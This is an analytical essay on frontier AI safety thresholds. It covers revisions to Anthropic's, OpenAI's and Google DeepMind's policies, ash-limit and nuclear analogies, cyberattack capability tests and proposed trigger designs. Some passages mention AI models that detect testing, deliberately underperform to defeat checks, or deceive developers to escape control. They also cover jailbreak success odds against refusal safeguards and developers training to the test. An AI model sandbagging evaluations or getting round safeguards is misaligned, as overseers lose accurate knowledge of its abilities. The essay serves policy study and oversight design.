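On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold, along with the attached duty to make a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

A critic could easily conclude that Anthropic removed a line just as its models reached it. Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, gives a different explanation. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

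Karnofsky openly says that new evidence of harm did not prompt the rewrite. He thought the old policy was badly designed and required security that Anthropic could not achieve in time without slowing down drastically. His account of the pressure is believable, and it is a good reason to let someone outside Anthropic decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead kept that decision and reduced the consequences of crossing one.

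The higher research threshold stayed mostly unchanged, since Anthropic already defined dramatic acceleration as fitting two years of progress into one, but the company lost the earlier warning. A few months after Anthropic removed that earlier threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) noted that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Later edits made this threshold harder to meet in some ways and easier in others. The July version is harder to meet because it adds a comparison with Anthropic's own fastest earlier progress. But it also counts an expected doubling, which is how Anthropic met the threshold in November. If the July revision was meant to avoid meeting the threshold, it failed within about four months.

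Anthropic made the new weapons threshold stricter by requiring that a model be able to replace scarce experts, where the February wording required only significant help. It also loosened the threshold by no longer requiring that the weapon be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", which doesn't explain either change. Without the evidence behind the new wording, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to cross overall.

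### Eight days before the safeguards

Anthropic's change to its security standard took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The company's reason for the change did concern harm. The weapons threshold is about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They are more likely to get one by tricking the safeguards than by stealing the weights, which few employees could do.

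Critics replied that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't defend against its own staff may not be able to defend against criminals either. They also suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. Nobody outside the company could check this, and readers disagreed about how many people the exemption covered. Some assumed 50 to 100, while one estimate was 2,000 to 3,000.

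Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that feasibility mattered as well as harm, though it doesn't prove that the company was in breach. Anthropic also had time to explain itself earlier. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had already recognised, when it launched its previous model, that the next ones might need the stronger safeguards.

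An older revision looks more like the O-ring case. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to provide the sixfold safety buffer its policy required. It judged the risk to be minimal, then doubled the time allowed between tests and dropped the buffer. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing both lapses. But missing a requirement without visible harm is poor evidence that it was unnecessary.

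### One danger, three decisions

In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because, it said, the danger did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. OpenAI had introduced the criteria in the same revision, so it dropped persuasion because it had changed its definition of a tracked danger, not because it had published new evidence that persuasion was safe.

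Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It said the change built on its own research into how AI manipulates people. Google had also just signed the European code of practice, which covers manipulation, so the law may have mattered as much as the research. Making a policy stricter requires evidence too, and the phrase "severe scale" in the new threshold leaves Google DeepMind free to decide what would count as crossing it.

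Anthropic had considered the same danger and decided in 2025 that it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The three companies had access to much the same public research, so their disagreement probably comes more from different ideas of what a framework is for than from different evidence about harm.

None of the revisions in the table needed approval from anyone outside the company. Anthropic comes closest, because its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But it promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders aren't guaranteed a chance to object beforehand. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, had to invite public comments before changing its radiation rules.

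### Learning from near misses

A near miss can provide evidence about harm without anyone being hurt, but only if someone investigates it as a possible failure. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for 11 months. The absence of an attack is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that 24 shuttle flights without a disaster were. Researchers could learn much more from the conversations by counting how often people asked for dangerous help, how much of it the model gave, and how many of those answers the classifiers would have blocked.

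Contractors are not typical users, so a company would also need to check a random sample of ordinary conversations. American blood-lead surveys similarly test children whether or not anyone suspects poisoning, which is how CDC knows what share of all children are exposed. Incident reports alone can't provide such a figure because, as with aircraft encounters with ash, nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

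Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the officer responsible for the policy. The board gets an update every quarter. The company must tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk, but under Anthropic's rules it only "may" tell the public. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but three of the four kinds it defines involve actual harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A bioweapon filter that was off for months without known harm would probably not qualify.

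Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if pilots report them promptly. An AI version would need reports from victims as well as developers, because a developer can see what a criminal asked its model but often not what the criminal did next. Someone would have to collect the developers' reports and match them with reports from hacked companies, which can see the damage but not which model helped.

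## How far does the ash case carry over to AI, and what kind of trigger does it suggest?

The 2010 ash limit held up because engine makers had set it far below the concentrations that stopped engines, and because aircraft rarely spend long in ash. An AI developer can choose a threshold the same way, but it has less evidence about where harm begins, and its models keep becoming more capable.

### What carries over

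The engine makers chose 2 milligrams, which lay between a concentration that engines had survived and one that had stopped them. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, we have only the lower of these two points. Anterola and colleagues record how far successive models got through the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and did not finish in any of 15 attempts. People have used it for a year without any publicly known catastrophe, so its level of ability is roughly comparable to the sand that jets had flown through. No known AI-assisted catastrophe marks the upper point, as the flights of 1982 and 1989 did for ash. A developer therefore has to work upwards from abilities that seem safe, which is a reason to move in small steps.

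Stand-in tests can mislead AI developers, as sand misled the engineers. Sand made ash look safer than it was, but AI tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. According to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder.

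The later ash rules set duties for each band and took account of flying time. AI developers have also begun to vary their rules with exposure. OpenAI, for example, makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

Rolls-Royce's declaration of how much ash its engines can take is harder to copy for AI. Engine makers were dealing with a natural hazard and knew the engines it could damage. AI developers make the hazard themselves, but it could damage hospitals, banks and power grids, whose owners can rarely say how severe an attack they would withstand. A developer can still declare what its model can do under specified test conditions, and which kinds of release its safeguards are good enough for.

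Someone has to check such a declaration. Behrens and Özcan cite Boeing, which did not give regulators or pilots critical information about an automatic flight-control feature on one of its aircraft. Two crashes of that aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed more than 300 people.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the mass of an ash sample, an AI model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Two honest testers using different limits could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

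Engineers can also run an engine in ash until it fails. Similarly, cyber testers can let a model wreck a simulated network without hurting anyone. For biological weapons, no ethical experiment can continue until the harm occurs.

Volcanic ash doesn't respond to safety rules, whereas an AI model may detect that it is being tested. Criminals also look for the weakest target, and defenders repair the flaws they know about, so the danger from a given ability can rise or fall after the test even if the model stays the same.

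Regulators could reopen airspace in April 2010 and close parts of it again in May, but an AI company cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. This matters even for companies that never publish weights, because others soon publish models that are nearly as good. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of testing, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with an earlier gap of 6 to 10 months. Holding back a closed model may therefore give defenders about half a year, or longer if the developers of open models hold back too.

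### What older industries do differently

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the AI Security Institute brought together AI experts and nuclear and aviation representatives at a summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the discussion has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that advanced AI keeps changing, has little history of accidents, and has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

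The reply shows that an industry can set limits before it has a long accident record. But an AI company may not be able to copy a nuclear limit, because nuclear engineers could build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. A more practical difficulty is that AI has many uses. A single tolerance can cover a jet engine because it has one job, but an AI threshold has to specify a particular task. Participants also warned against applying one standard to every danger, since there is a long record of cybercrime but not of loss of control over AI.

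Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, governments define how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they stay within it. Checks continue after a product reaches the market. Danish regulators, for example, can reassess a medicine's benefits and risks as reports of side effects arrive. The numbers and the kinds of rule vary. France's limit on the chance of reactor failure is ten times stricter than America's, while Britain relies more on individual safety cases.

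AI companies, by contrast, were defining acceptable risk themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call "an inversion" of normal practice. Their survey of company policies dates from October 2024, before California and the European Union began to enforce duties on developers. The criticism still largely applies, since those laws let each company choose its own capability thresholds. The ash limit had a similar weakness, because the regulator depended on the engine makers for the number. But the regulator could reject the engine makers' number, and airlines couldn't choose a different one.

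### The parts of a trigger

The ash rules suggest six parts for an AI trigger. The cyber example in the table is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Ash | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Named task | Keep an engine running safely in ash | Break into a simulated company network that has no deliberate way in |
| Release condition | Time spent in the ash | Public access through the company's servers, with filters |
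| Test and computing budget | Engine tests at a known concentration | 110 runs of up to 100 million tokens each, with named software and safeguards off |
| Decision rule for uncertain results | Assume the top of the forecast range | The model has crossed unless the upper 95 percent limit on its success rate is below 5 percent |
| Response for each band | Normal flying, extra checks, or a safety case | Normal release, stronger safeguards, or vetted users only |
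| Expiry date | The forecast covers 24 hours | Three months after the test, or sooner if the model changes |

The test and the release condition need separate measurements. Testing the model with safeguards off shows what it can do, while testing the safeguards shows how much of that ability would reach a criminal. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would still have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring might stop that person sooner, so a company should test the whole system rather than rely on the refusal rate.

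The company needs to set the response to each band in advance. In this example, a model in the lowest band could go on general release with ordinary monitoring. In the middle band, the company would have to add filters and tighten security, and could not publish the weights. In the top band, only vetted users would have access, and only after an outside body had accepted a safety case.

An expired result should move the model up a band until the company tests it again. Otherwise the company would gain by letting its results go out of date. Nuclear operators in the United States and Britain must similarly submit fresh evidence of safety to renew their licences. The test can also go out of date, as ExploitBench did, which is a good reason to keep the expiry period short.

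### A ladder of cyber triggers

Anterola and colleagues' proposal for cyberattacks already has several of these parts. They want a series of minimum triggers, or "floors", that would apply to every company. The floors progress from a model helping with multi-step attacks, to finding software flaws by itself, to breaking into well-defended targets without help.

The lowest floor requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack at all. Testers must specify the software, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. Anterola and colleagues prefer "at all" to a figure such as 5 percent because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a company could argue endlessly about the figure. These are fair reasons to treat the first success as a warning.

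To track how well AI systems find and exploit flaws, they propose a collection of 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws, of which the best system solved about 20 percent. They would track this ability separately from the ability to carry out complete attacks because the two can improve at different rates. AI systems had already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so the discovery floor would already apply to such software.

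The top of the ladder is less well defined. Anterola and colleagues measure complete attacks on the same weakly defended network they use for the lowest floor. Zero Energy, the institute's harder network, would be a better test, but OpenAI's two Astra models have already beaten it. The next test network therefore probably needs a security team actively defending it. Irregular's "elite" challenges could also help, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of them.

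The best argument for shared floors comes from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions Anthropic took went beyond what the policy required. A shared floor would have required both companies to act.

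Anterola and colleagues call their floor "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". An outside tester can run the simulated attack, but nobody has the power to inspect every company's safeguards and penalise any company that misses a shared standard.

### Abilities that give early warning

A company can also watch for the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) calls these "precursory capabilities" and wants experts to agree on a standard list of them for each major danger. A company would then respond to the skills that come just before the dangerous ability.

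Step counts on the 32-step attack show how much warning this might give. Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, but neither completed the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and did complete it. Opus 4.5 would have triggered a warning set at ten steps more than four months earlier. Ten is easy to pick in hindsight, but even a rough warning would have been more useful than a record showing only that the earlier models failed to complete the attack. Testers could also concentrate on the steps that stop most models, which in this attack are moving from one machine to another and getting the data out.

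It is hard to know whether a skill is really necessary. An attacker who can't exploit a software flaw may get in with a phishing email instead, and a person can supply a skill that the model lacks. A missing skill is therefore better evidence of what a model can't do alone than of what it can't help an attacker do.

Critics may also say that experts will never agree on the list, or will agree too late. An international standard usually takes about three years, and an ability that doubled every four months would grow 512-fold in that time. Pistillo proposes starting with the parts that experts already agree on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and making a formal standard later. This seems practical for cyberattacks, which testers already divide into steps, but it would be harder for AI research, where experts disagree about which skills limit progress.

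Pistillo would combine the list with safety cases. A company would pause if its model had one of the listed skills and it could not make a convincing case that the model was safe. It would check this before developing the model further, before using it internally, and before releasing it to the public. The earlier checks are needed because an AI model can be dangerous while it is still in the laboratory, whereas an airline needs only one check, before it flies.

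### A margin for growth

A trigger also has to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a measured ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. The company tests its best model every three months and needs one month to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger on one test, so the company doesn't learn that the trigger has been crossed until the next test three months later, and the safeguards aren't ready until a month after that. The ability will have doubled by then, so the trigger has to be at half the feared level.

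In general,

trigger = feared level / 2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*)

where *t* is the time between tests, *s* is the time needed to install safeguards and *d* is the doubling time.

If growth is twice as fast, the ability doubles every two months and quadruples in four, so the trigger should be at a quarter of the feared level. If the company leaves it at half, the model can reach the feared level after two months, a month before the next test. By that test it is about 40 percent above the feared level, and when the safeguards are ready it is at twice that level. The public has then been unprotected for two months, even though the company tested on time and responded as fast as it had promised.

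| Doubling time | Trigger if tests come every three months | Trigger if tests come every month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71 percent of the feared level | 84 percent |
| 4.7 months | 55 percent | 74 percent |
| 4 months | 50 percent | 71 percent |
| 2 months | 25 percent | 50 percent |

These doubling times are realistic. The first two are the AI Security Institute's successive estimates for cyber tasks, and the institute also calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's results on software tasks. A company that had used the 8-month estimate would have set its trigger at 71 percent of the feared level, and within three months that trigger would have been too high. It is also reasonable to plan for growth at twice the expected speed, since METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled.

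The table shows that testing more often lets a company set a higher trigger. At a two-month doubling time, monthly tests allow a trigger at half the feared level instead of a quarter. Preparing safeguards in advance also allows a higher trigger, and may be cheaper than delaying a product.

This margin covers only growth, and the company needs a second one because it doesn't know the dangerous level. Suppose experts fear a model that can complete cyber tasks that take a person 40 hours, but think the danger could begin at a quarter of that. The safety margin lowers the limit to 10 hours, and the growth margin lowers the trigger to 5. The longest task in the institute's collection takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute could test for a 5-hour trigger but not a 40-hour one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the 5-hour trigger by May 2026.

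The calculation assumes steady growth in something that can keep doubling. It doesn't work for a success rate, which can't rise above 100 percent, and it gives too little protection if capability jumps suddenly with one new model. A model whose weights are published needs a different margin, because the company can't add safeguards later. Users can retrain the model or build better software around it, so the margin has to cover all the improvement they might make while the model remains useful.

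### Training to the test

One objection is that developers who want to stay below a capability trigger will make their models fail the test. They could remove the specific skills the test measures and leave similar ones in place, or choose test software that brings out less of a model's ability.

A company could also avoid a trigger by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues set their threshold for AI research at five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. The usual rate is about 16 points a year on the index they use. A model that gained 25 points in three months would be progressing about six times as fast as usual and would cross the threshold. If the company released the model a month later, the same gain would be spread over four months, and the rate would be less than five times the usual one. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that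 outside auditors may need to see models earlier.

An outside evaluator can make this kind of gaming harder by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them regularly and choosing the software. It can also compare results on related tests. A model that exploits difficult new flaws but fails easy steps of a simulated attack deserves a closer look. If a developer removes the dangerous ability so thoroughly that the model fails unfamiliar tests too, the trigger has served its purpose. Gaming remains an open question, as the OECD's account says, because a model that deliberately underperforms could defeat many of these checks at once.

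### Bargaining over bands

Bands may also lead to bargaining, because companies can dispute each boundary. There is some evidence for this in aviation, where airlines complained about the 2-milligram limit and regulators had added a band up to 4 milligrams within a month.

A single threshold also encourages bargaining, usually with more at stake. If crossing it means stopping work on a valuable model, staff will feel the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. A company has less reason to dispute a close result when the next band means better filters or fewer users instead of a complete stop. Regulators also got time limits and safety cases in return for allowing the 4-milligram band.

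Companies should therefore be free to dispute the evidence for a model's band, but an outside body should have to approve any change to the boundaries or the duties. Models with published weights are the exception, because no duty imposed after release can reduce the exposure. A single threshold with a wide margin below it makes more sense for them.
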